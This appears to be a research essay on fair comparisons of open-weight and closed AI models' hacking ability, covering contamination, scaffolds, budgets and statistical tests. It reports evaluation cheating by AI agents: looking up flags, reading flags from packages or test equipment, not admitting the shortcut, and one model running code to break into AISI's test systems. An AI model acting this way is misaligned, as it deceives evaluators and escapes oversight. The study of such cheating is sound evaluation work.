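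CTF-Dojo also matters for current lag estimates. CAISI took the 285 challenges in its CTF-Archive benchmark from a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University, apparently the same one that supplied CTF-Dojo's 658. A developer who trained a model on CTF-Dojo could have unintentionally trained it on part of CAISI's test. There is no evidence that Z.ai or any closed developer did so, but the challenges and the tools for training on them are public.

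Adding more public benchmarks may not help, because many of them share challenges. All 36 challenges in HackWorld, for example, come from NYU CTF Bench, Cybench and InterCode-CTF. A model that has memorised those older benchmarks would also have an advantage on HackWorld.

### Public and private tests

If public solutions raise open-weight models' scores more than closed models', open-weight models should do relatively worse on private tests. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 allow a rough comparison in software engineering. In SWE-bench Verified, which is public, agents repair real bugs in open-source projects, while in PortBench, which is private, they rewrite command-line programs in another language.

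GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on the public test and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On the private test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. The gap grew from 11.8 to 19.0 percentage points, as one would expect if GLM-5.2 had benefited more from contamination.

Most of that growth comes from the percentage scale, though, because Opus 4.8 was already close to the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified. The rough conversion to CAISI's ability scale gives a gap of 138 points on the public test and 134 on the private one. The table shows the same comparison for two other closed models.

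| Closed model | Lead over GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified (public) | Lead on PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 138 points (87.1% to 75.3%) | 134 points (60.7% to 41.7%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 points (81.0% to 75.3%) | 278 points (78.0% to 41.7%) |
| Mythos Preview | 180 points (89.6% to 75.3%) | 300 points (80.1% to 41.7%) |

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have much larger leads over GLM-5.2 on the private test than on the public one. But contamination of GLM-5.2 alone can't explain the table, since it would have increased Opus 4.8's lead as well. GPT-5.5 also trails Opus 4.8 on the public test and beats it easily on the private one, although both are closed models. Either Opus 4.8 benefited from contamination too, or the tests measure different skills.

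The tests probably differ in other ways too. Rewriting a whole program takes more sustained work than repairing one bug. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. It scored PortBench by the highest share of hidden checks that an agent's program passed, and SWE-bench Verified by the share of relevant checks passed. Neither score is a simple count of solved tasks, so the conversion to ability points is rough for both. Chance also matters, since CAISI's reported standard errors translate to about 30 points on Opus 4.8's public lead and 43 on its private one.

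The closest thing to a private check of GLM-5.2 on hacking comes from Irregular, which ran the model on its own servers. Irregular used three sets of tasks: short technical problems called Atomic Tasks, multi-stage attacks called CyScenarioBench, and open-ended research on real targets called FrontierCyber. GLM-5.2 did best on the Atomic Tasks. It solved three that required several steps of exploitation, low-level debugging and a new approach after the first one failed. It solved nothing in the other two sets, although it often completed the early stages of an attack.

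CAISI, using mostly public benchmarks, considers Opus 4.6 the model most similar to GLM-5.2. If public solutions had greatly inflated GLM-5.2's scores, it should have fallen well behind Opus 4.6 on private tasks. Irregular rates GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less reliable, and found comparable technical depth on short tasks. GLM-5.2 did fall behind on CyScenarioBench, but it showed the same weakness on long attacks in AISI's range, so contamination isn't needed to explain the gap.

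Lebovic's small test on unpublished vulnerabilities, where GLM-5.1 ranked above Opus 4.6, gives no sign of a hidden gap either. The LessWrong comparison found a larger gap on private benchmarks, but most of its benchmarks didn't test hacking. The evidence on hacking tasks is thinner and doesn't clearly show the same pattern.

### New challenges and live competitions

Developers can't train a model on a challenge that didn't exist when they collected the training data. This protects a comparison only if the challenge is newer than the training data of every model in it, and the protection expires as new models come out. ExploitBench's browser bugs date from after 2023, so they were new to the models of 2024 but not necessarily to those of 2026. Using a new challenge also doesn't prevent a model from looking up the solution once someone has published it.

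Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents during live competitions, before any writeups exist. All agents share one team account to avoid filling the public scoreboard. A program between the agents and the competition server keeps a separate record of what each agent has solved. It forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself, so one agent's success doesn't affect another's test.

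The agents solved an average of 6.3% of the challenges in five 2025 competitions, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. The test used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each in two scaffolds, with three attempts of about $3. Contamination is a plausible cause of the gap, because the NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023 and all three models have training data from 2024 or later. But the live challenges may have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, suggest similar difficulty overall, though Lee and colleagues consider them a coarse measure and don't claim to have separated the two causes.

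All three models' scores dropped by about 150 to 170 points on CAISI's scale, and their ranking stayed the same. If contamination caused the drop, it barely affected the differences between these models. None of them was open-weight, so the result doesn't show whether contamination would affect open-weight and closed models similarly.

Lee and colleagues also tried to detect memorised solutions by telling two of the models not to use prior knowledge of the challenge. The number of solved challenges fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. They interpret this as a sign of contamination, but the drop could be due to chance. They also told the models not to use "any pre-trained knowledge", which could have discouraged them from using ordinary security knowledge.

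Live competitions are hard to use for estimating a lag. A competition happens once, so the open-weight model and every older closed model it might match have to take part at the same time, and developers may have withdrawn some of those closed models by then. Lee and colleagues could not include Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their follow-up experiment because it had become unavailable. The solve counts are also small. The best combination of model and scaffold solved about 17 live challenges, and three of the six combinations solved about nine.

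### New flags and rewritten challenges

An easier remedy is to keep the challenge and change the flag. *HackSynth* (2024) points out that InterCode-CTF stores fixed flags, although the flags on the original picoCTF website can change over time and between users. A new flag defeats an agent that copies the old one, as agents did in 63 of the 71 lookups in the CTFusion study, but an agent can still follow the rest of the writeup.

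Changing the secret flag does not stop a model from using a memorised method. In Dynastic, a Cybench challenge, the code encrypts a message by moving each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, counting from zero. The word FLAG becomes FMCJ, and moving the letters back by 0, 1, 2 and 3 places recovers it. If the organisers change the secret to CODE, the encrypted text becomes CPFH, but the same steps decrypt it. A model that remembers only the old flag will fail, but one that remembers the method can still succeed without working out how the code behaves.

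Human hackers also rely on methods they remember, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily cheating. Its score is misleading when it recognises a particular challenge but couldn't find the same kind of flaw in unfamiliar software.

Changing the environment can also affect scores for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Zhuo and colleagues varied the flags, network ports, file locations and other details in CTF-Dojo between attempts. Over four attempts, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 without them. They attribute this partly to fresh setups sometimes repairing faults in the original ones. Evaluators therefore can't treat the score difference between fixed and randomised versions as a direct measure of memorisation.

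In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF and rewrote the code of each in 23 ways without changing the underlying solution. They tested nine models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2. Renaming the parts of a program had little effect, which suggests that the models weren't relying on familiar names. Average success was still between 88% and 95% when they added one type of useless code, but it fell to 64% when they combined several types, and to 28% when they used a separate tool to disguise the code by encrypting its text and compressing it.

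Disguised code is harder for anyone to analyse, so the large drops don't prove that the models had memorised the originals. The models could still have memorised them despite the small effect of renaming, since the method stayed the same in every version. The test is also limited as a comparison of open-weight and closed models, because Honarvar and colleagues kept only challenges that four closed models could solve reliably, which excluded any that only open-weight models could solve.

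### Blocking the internet and reading transcripts

Cutting off internet access stops agents from looking up solutions online, but it also blocks legitimate uses of the web. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that agents used the web to install software, read documentation and consult a database of factored numbers for cryptography challenges. CAISI therefore decided to run coding tests fully offline but to let agents install packages and visit approved websites in hacking tests.

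That compromise could still let an agent install a package that contains the flag, unless the evaluator blocked it. In the CTFusion study, one agent installed the software package that accompanies NYU CTF Bench and read the flag directly from it. Access to the wider internet creates risks beyond looking up solutions. In one AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own test systems, but failed.

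CAISI admits that its Cybench prompts did not prohibit looking up flags or writeups, so GPT-5 and o3 may not have broken any stated rule. When a rule is missing or ambiguous, the score partly depends on how each model interprets the task, which makes results harder to compare. Evaluators can state the rule, check the transcripts and count any solution that breaks it as a failure.

CAISI found that automated reviewers worked better when they had the intended solution and examples of what to flag. It also combined several reviewers' judgements because individual reviewers sometimes made mistakes. Asking the tested model whether it cheated is much less reliable. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, and Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for that step.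 According to AISI, cheating significantly affected the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

Transcript review can catch an agent looking up a solution because the agent has to visit a website or open a file. Training contamination leaves no such trace. A model that memorized the solution to the Dynastic challenge during training can write the same few lines of code and submit the same flag as one that solves it from scratch.

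## What a fair comparison requires

Whether a matched or a best-effort comparison is fairer depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, and some questions need a third design.

### Three questions

A company choosing a model for a scaffold it already uses needs a matched comparison with its own prompts and limits, on tasks like its own. It doesn't have to tune anything for a particular model. A refusal counts as a failure, because the company's staff would get the same refusal.

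Measuring how far apart two models are in ability requires a best-effort comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and readers usually take such figures as measures of the gap in ability.

A defender may instead want to know what a user with a certain amount of money and skill can obtain. To answer this, the evaluator fixes the user's skill and budget and lets everything else vary. The user may pick the cheapest host, run a weak model dozens of times, fine-tune it or combine several models. Refusals count unless the user could get around them, as Kassianik and colleagues largely did with GPT-5.6 Sol once OpenAI verified their account.

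*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) gave six models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same budget of up to $3 per attempt on 240 CTF challenges and counted any attempt that went over as a failure. At the prices behind AISI's cost estimates for its cyber range, $3 pays for about 3.5 million tokens with Opus 4.6, 6.5 million with GLM-5.2 and 250 million with V4-Pro. Every agent also kept its scaffold's default configuration, so the study can't show what a skilled user would have added. To measure that, an evaluator could recruit people with known experience, give them equal budgets, and assign them at random to open-weight or closed models.

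The rest of the protocol is mainly for the question about ability, which is the hardest of the three to answer fairly.

### Crossing scaffolds with models

The evaluator starts with private tasks, because public ones may be in some models' training data, and splits them into two sets. One set is for tuning, and nobody uses the other until all the settings are final.

Every model then runs in several scaffolds, for example the closed developer's own, one that the open-weight developer recommends and one from neither company. This is a crossed design, and it measures something that a single scaffold can't. CAISI's formula for the chance that a model solves a task contains only the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Adding the scaffold takes two more terms. For model $i$, task $j$ and scaffold $k$,

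$$\log\frac{p_{ijk}}{1-p_{ijk}} = \theta_i + \beta_k + \gamma_{ik} - \delta_j$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty, as before. The scaffold effect $\beta_k$ is the help that scaffold $k$ gives to every model alike. The interaction $\gamma_{ik}$ is the extra help or harm that it gives to model $i$ in particular. To make the split unique, the scaffold effects average zero, and so do the interactions for each model and for each scaffold. In scaffold $k$, model 1 leads model 2 by

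$$(\theta_1 - \theta_2) + (\gamma_{1k} - \gamma_{2k})$$

The general scaffold effect cancels out, so only the interaction can make the gap change from one scaffold to another.

In the following invented example, all tasks have a difficulty of zero, and scaffold B is better than scaffold A for both models but helps the open-weight model more.

| | Scaffold A | Scaffold B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.5, or 62% solved | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.7, or 67% solved |
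| Open-weight model | −0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −1.3, or 21% solved | −0.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, or 52% solved |
| Closed model's lead | 1.8 | 0.6 |

One unit equals about 174 points on CAISI's scale, so the lead is 313 points in scaffold A and 104 in scaffold B. Ability here means the average over these two scaffolds, so the difference in ability is 1.2 units, or 208 points, and adding a third scaffold could change it. An evaluator who used only scaffold A would report a lead of 313 points and see nothing wrong in the data.

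Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran a full crossed design on medical tasks. They tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each on 107 tasks, which makes 8,025 runs. The model files, hosting software, context length and one-hour time limit stayed the same throughout. They then divided the variation in average scores into four parts:

$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{scaffold}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{runs}}$$

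Each part is a sum of squared deviations. The last one covers differences between repeated runs of the same pair. The scaffold and the interaction together made up about a quarter of the total.

Other studies differ widely on how much the scaffold matters. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites results from Claw-SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, in which the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four scaffolds over many benchmarks and found that the range across models was 5.2 times the range across scaffolds. Such ratios depend on which models and scaffolds are tested. The Harbor analysis also has no interaction term, so if a scaffold suits some models and harms others, the effect ends up in the error term. The Harbor result is good evidence that models matter more than scaffolds on average,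 but the gap between two particular models could still change a lot with the scaffold.

### Equal tuning effort

An evaluator can measure tuning effort in engineer hours, money spent on trial runs or the number of configurations tried. If one model gets more tries, chance alone will give it an advantage. Suppose all configurations are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. On average, the best of ten scores will be about 4.6 points too high and the best of two about 1.7 points too high, which gives the model with ten tries an unearned advantage of 2.9 points. Rerunning the chosen configuration on test tasks that were not used for tuning removes this bias.

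A fair comparison cannot assume that every model performs best in its developer's own scaffold. *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites AgencyBench's finding that closed models perform best in their developers' own systems. But *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compared pairings of models and scaffolds on three benchmarks of terminal and professional work, found exceptions. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of the benchmarks but did better with OpenHands, an independent scaffold, on the third. GPT did not get its highest score with Codex on any of the three.

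The best scaffold for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek also changed from one benchmark to the next. The tuning tasks therefore have to resemble the test tasks. A scaffold that works best on short CTF challenges may work poorly on a cyber range.

Engineers who use one model every day will probably tune it better than a model they have just downloaded, even if they spend the same number of hours on each. Automating the tuning could reduce this advantage. The software that Fan and colleagues used to diagnose failures and rewrite the scaffold could run for the same number of rounds on every model. An evaluator would still have to choose a model to do the rewriting, and that model might write instructions that work best for models like itself.

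### Hosting, budgets and repeated runs

Before the main test, the evaluator should run some tasks with many turns and tool calls on both the chosen host and the developer's own service. A second host can also rule out an explanation for a bad result. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, without help from its scaffold, scored zero with two providers, one serving the model at 16 bits and the other at 8. Rounding to 8 bits was therefore probably not the cause.

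McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores as a curve over a wide range of token limits and comparing models at equal limits. Their own tests also equalised compaction by having the scaffold summarise every model's history at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window in the study, so no model had to work from a summary sooner than another. This is right for a matched comparison, but in a best-effort comparison it would handicap any model that makes good use of a longer history.

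Repeated runs show differences that a list of solved tasks doesn't. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026, *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*) ran GPT-5 on 30 web challenges in three scaffolds, attempting each challenge three times per scaffold. It solved 19 challenges at least once in each scaffold, but it succeeded in 45 of 90 runs with a single agent, 50 when a second agent reviewed its actions, and 53 when a third agent also made a plan.

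Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19 challenges, and Bouchari and colleagues call its performance comparable. But because of usage limits, it had only one run per challenge. GPT-5 averaged between 15 and 17.7 solved challenges per round of 30 across the three scaffolds, so with one attempt per challenge, Claude Code did slightly better than all three.

Even ten runs leave a lot of room for chance. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. If Kimi K3 had the same true rate as the model with six successes, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. If it had the same true rate as the model with seven, this would occur about 2% of the time.

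### Reviewing transcripts and recording what happened

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) show how much reviewing transcripts can change a comparison. They ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges with web access, once under each of three prompts. The first prompt had no rule about cheating. The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual flaw and not to search for the flag or a solution. The severe prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The reviewers counted a solution as clean only if the transcript contained no sign of attempted or successful cheating.

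| Prompt | Opus 4.8: all solved | Opus 4.8: clean | GLM-5.1: all solved | GLM-5.1: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 19 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Standard | 20 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Severe | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

When the prompt doesn't forbid cheating, Opus 4.8 leads by seven challenges if every correct flag counts, but trails by one if only clean solutions count. The clean count is misleading because Opus solved 20 challenges cleanly once the prompt forbade cheating. It had taken shortcuts on challenges it could mostly solve without them. Discarding shortcut solutions from runs that didn't forbid them can therefore understate a model's ability.

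The gap disappeared under the severe prompt, where Opus solved six fewer challenges than under the standard prompt and GLM-5.1 solved one more. With one run per challenge, chance may explain much of this change. The threat may also have made Opus avoid legitimate steps that looked forbidden.

Kouremetis and colleagues used an AI reviewer to check transcripts for cheating, but it missed signs of it in transcripts of more than 100 messages. So they added a program that searched for suspicious commands, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

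Kouremetis and colleagues sorted attempts into five groups: clean solutions, solutions with cheating, failures with cheating, ordinary failures and timeouts. They had no group for refusals or broken runs. Under the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 attempts within six messages, often without using a tool, and they excluded all 23. A simple table of solved tasks would have made the model look unable to hack.

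Two further studies suggest that much of a scaffold's effect is on whether the agent finishes its work. In the medical study, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent answered than in how good the answers were on questions that all of them answered. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measures valid completion separately from success for the same reason. DeepSeek V4 Flash validly completed between 91% and 94% of its runs in all four scaffolds, but its success still varied with the scaffold, so unfinished runs can't explain the differences for that model.

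Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed, 30 fail, 20 end in a refusal and 10 end early because the connection to the host fails. Its success rate is 40% of all attempts, 44% without the broken runs, and 57% without the broken runs or the refusals. For a user who can't get around the refusals, 44% is the best estimate. The 57% is an estimate of ability only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. If it mostly refuses the hard ones, 57% is too high. A report that gives all four counts lets readers choose the figure that fits their question.

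Evaluators can repeat runs that break for technical reasons, as McFadyen and colleagues did when a call to a model timed out. They have to confirm from the log that the cause lay outside the model, and they have to apply the same rule to every model. Otherwise the repeats give one side extra attempts.

Refusals are better measured in a separate test. CAISI ran ten ExploitBench tasks with the developers' safeguards switched on and recorded how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter stopped it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of the ten tasks.

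### Error bars and paired tests

In CAISI's results on CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2's 39.3% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and Opus 4.8's 48.4% has one of 3.0. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 9.1 points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2.9^2 + 3.0^2} \approx 4.2$$

The 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 17.3 points, about two standard errors in each direction. Opus 4.8 is probably better in this setup, but its lead could be tiny or almost twice the reported size.

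Both models attempted the same challenges, however, so the errors are probably not independent. If the set happens to contain many easy challenges, both scores rise together and the difference hardly changes. A paired analysis makes use of this by looking only at the challenges that one model solved and the other didn't. If $b$ challenges went only to Opus 4.8 and $c$ only to GLM-5.2, out of $n$ in total, the standard error of the difference is

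$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

CAISI's standard errors match what one attempt at each of the 285 challenges would produce, which means GLM-5.2 solved 112 and Opus 4.8 solved 138. CAISI doesn't publish how many challenges both models solved, so the table shows three possibilities.

| Solved by both | Only Opus 4.8 | Only GLM-5.2 | Standard error | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
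| 54 | 84 | 58 | 4.1 points | 1.0 to 17.2 |
| 85 | 53 | 27 | 3.1 points | 3.1 to 15.2 |
| 112 | 26 | 0 | 1.7 points | 5.8 to 12.5 |

The first row is roughly what one would expect if the two models' successes were independent. The last row is the opposite extreme, in which Opus 4.8 solved every challenge that GLM-5.2 did. The truth is probably in between, so pairing would make the estimate more precise without extra runs.

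An evaluator with several runs per task can resample whole tasks instead. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, drew 10,000 random samples from their 20 targets, keeping all results for each target together. When agents couldn't see the target's source code, three agents working independently found and confirmed 20 percentage points more flaws than one agent, with an interval of 8.3 to 33.3. With the source code, the advantage was 6.7 points, and the interval started at zero.

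A change in the gap is harder to measure than the gap itself because it involves four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the change has a standard error of 6. Even with 285 challenges, an evaluator who didn't pair the results could fail to detect that a scaffold had shifted the gap by 10 points. The intervals in the table don't account for such shifts, because they cover only random variation between runs and the choice of tasks within one setup.

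### The ProjectDiscovery study

*Watching Agents Work* (Koyalwar, 2026), a study from the security company ProjectDiscovery, shows how these problems combine. In it, open-weight and closed models tried to hack 54 deliberately vulnerable websites without source code or hints. The open-weight models together solved 52, and the closed models together solved 48.

A paired test can be exact here even though the study's summary doesn't list which targets each side missed. The open-weight side missed only two, so the closed side can have solved at most two that the open-weight side didn't. That leaves three cases. If the two sides were equally good, each target that only one side solved would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be:

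| Only open-weight models | Only closed models | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.289 |

The difference isn't significant at the 0.05 level in any of the three cases. The closed side solved 48 of 54, so the open-weight side would have needed to solve all 54 to reach significance (p = 0.031). The test was too easy to show that one side was modestly better.

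Both totals also combine results from several models. The open-weight total of 52 comes from four models. Kimi K3, the strongest, solved 45, and the other three solved seven that it missed. The closed total covers several Anthropic models up to Opus 4.8, and the summary gives no separate score for the best of them. Kimi K3 alone solved fewer targets than the closed pool. A pool gains from every added model much as a single model gains from extra attempts, so comparing four open-weight models with one closed model would be an unequal test, as would the reverse.

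The comparison leaves out the newest closed models. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable refused the tasks, even after Koyalwar went through Anthropic's verification for security researchers. Their absence matters for the question about ability, because they are the strongest closed models. Leaving them out is reasonable for a user in Koyalwar's position, who can't use them anyway.

Changes to Koyalwar's own scaffold moved the results by more than the four targets that separate the two groups. His reading of the failures suggests why. Of 54 failed runs, 46 had attacked the right flaw but couldn't finish, for example because of a badly encoded character, and small changes to a scaffold could turn many of these into successes. He concludes that he can't measure a difference between the two groups, which is a weaker and better supported claim than that they are equal.

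Half of the successful runs departed from the intended solution. Some found a different real flaw, which ought to count, and others took the flag from the test equipment. Koyalwar could work out why the open-weight models did this because they print their full reasoning, but the closed models returned only summaries that left out most of what he needed. A reviewer who relies on the models' reasoning will therefore find more misconduct in open-weight models, even if closed models behave the same. Rules based on commands and their output avoid this problem because an evaluator can see both for every model.

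### Three objections

No common scaffold is neutral, so a matched comparison always favours some models over others. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three closed models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. However, they ran each combination of model and scaffold on only 15 tasks, once per task, so chance could explain the change in ranking.

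A crossed design reports the gap between models in each scaffold, so readers can see whether the closed model leads in all of them or only in some, and no scaffold has to be neutral. *When Agents Fail* offers a way to choose scaffolds that are at least not badly skewed. It divides a model's score in one scaffold by the same model's best score in any scaffold. OpenCode scored highest on this measure, with similar values for all three models in the study. But in Wiz's security test, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two thirds of its score in OpenCode, so a scaffold that works about equally well for three models can still work badly for a fourth.

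Critics of best-effort comparisons can fairly object that tuning has no natural end, since someone can always try another prompt. McFadyen and colleagues make a related point about shared setups, which make results comparable but don't guarantee that any model has shown its full ability. The evaluator can address this by fixing the amount of tuning in advance and reporting the gap as tuning proceeds. Suppose the closed model leads by 15 points before tuning, by 8 after ten hours of work on each model, and by 6 after both twenty and forty hours. The last twenty hours didn't change the gap, though further work might. The evaluator should then draw conclusions only about what forty hours of tuning can achieve, not about the most that either model could do.

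Comparing models across several agent designs can be inexpensive, so the last objection, cost, is weaker than it sounds. David and Gervais tested five ways of organising agents with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Kimi K2) on 20 targets, with and without source code. All 600 runs cost $40.88 in fees and took less than 13 hours on one computer. The agent design mattered far more than the choice between the two best models. The share of confirmed flaws ranged from 36.7% to 64.2% across the five designs, while Kimi K2 reached 52.0% and GPT-5.2 reached 50.0%. The runs were short, averaging two and a half minutes, and each combination was run only once. Koyalwar's tests took longer, but Kimi K3 attempted all 54 targets for $24.09.

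Long tasks cost more to run, but a government institute can afford them. By AISI's estimates, ten more runs of "The Last Ones" in a second scaffold would cost about $850 with Opus 4.6 and $460 with GLM-5.2. Paying engineers to adapt the scaffold would probably cost more than the runs.

An evaluator does not have to test every combination of model, scaffold, prompt and host. With four models, three scaffolds, two prompts, two hosts and five runs on each of 100 tasks, that would take 24,000 runs. Testing every model with every scaffold, but with one prompt and one host, takes 6,000, and a smaller set of tasks is enough to check the effects of prompts and hosts. Shorter token budgets need no extra runs, because the evaluator can calculate their results from the longer runs.

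### What a report should disclose

Readers can't judge a comparison without knowing its setup, and evaluators sometimes don't know how their own setup differs from others'. CAISI had been running the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a rule, so CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had published.

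The table lists what a report on hacking ability should contain and what AISI's and CAISI's studies of GLM-5.2 disclose.

| A report should give | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, and whether they are public | 70 private tasks and a private range | Mostly public benchmarks, all named |
| Scaffold and prompts | Not described | Scaffold named, hacking prompts not given |
| Tuning for each model | None specific to open-weight models | Z.ai's recommended settings, no scaffold tuning described |
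| Hosting | Outside providers, not named | Own servers, 8-bit version, two checks against Z.ai's scores |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per attempt, repeated at 50 million | 1 million weighted tokens, or 300 messages on ExploitBench |
| Number of runs | 5 per task, 10 on the range | Not stated |
| Uncertainty | Lowest and highest of the range runs | Standard errors and 95% intervals |
| Refusals | Some by V4-Pro, number not given | Separate test |
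| Technical failures | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transcript review | Not described | Not described |
| Results for each task | Not published | Not published |

AISI's study is strong on private tasks and budgets but weak on hosting and uncertainty, and CAISI's is the reverse. CAISI does publish how it weights tokens in its budget. An output token counts fully, each new input token counts 23%, and every input token adds another 2% each time the model reads it. The gaps on transcript review may only be gaps in reporting, since AISI says elsewhere that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results.

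Neither study reports results for GLM-5.2 and its closed competitors in a second scaffold, so neither can estimate the interaction between model and scaffold or show how much the lag depends on the scaffold.

Publishing the results for each task would be the easiest improvement. AISI could replace the names of its private tasks with numbers to avoid revealing their content. Anyone could then run a paired test on GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 and see whether the two models succeed on the same tasks or reach similar totals by solving different ones.
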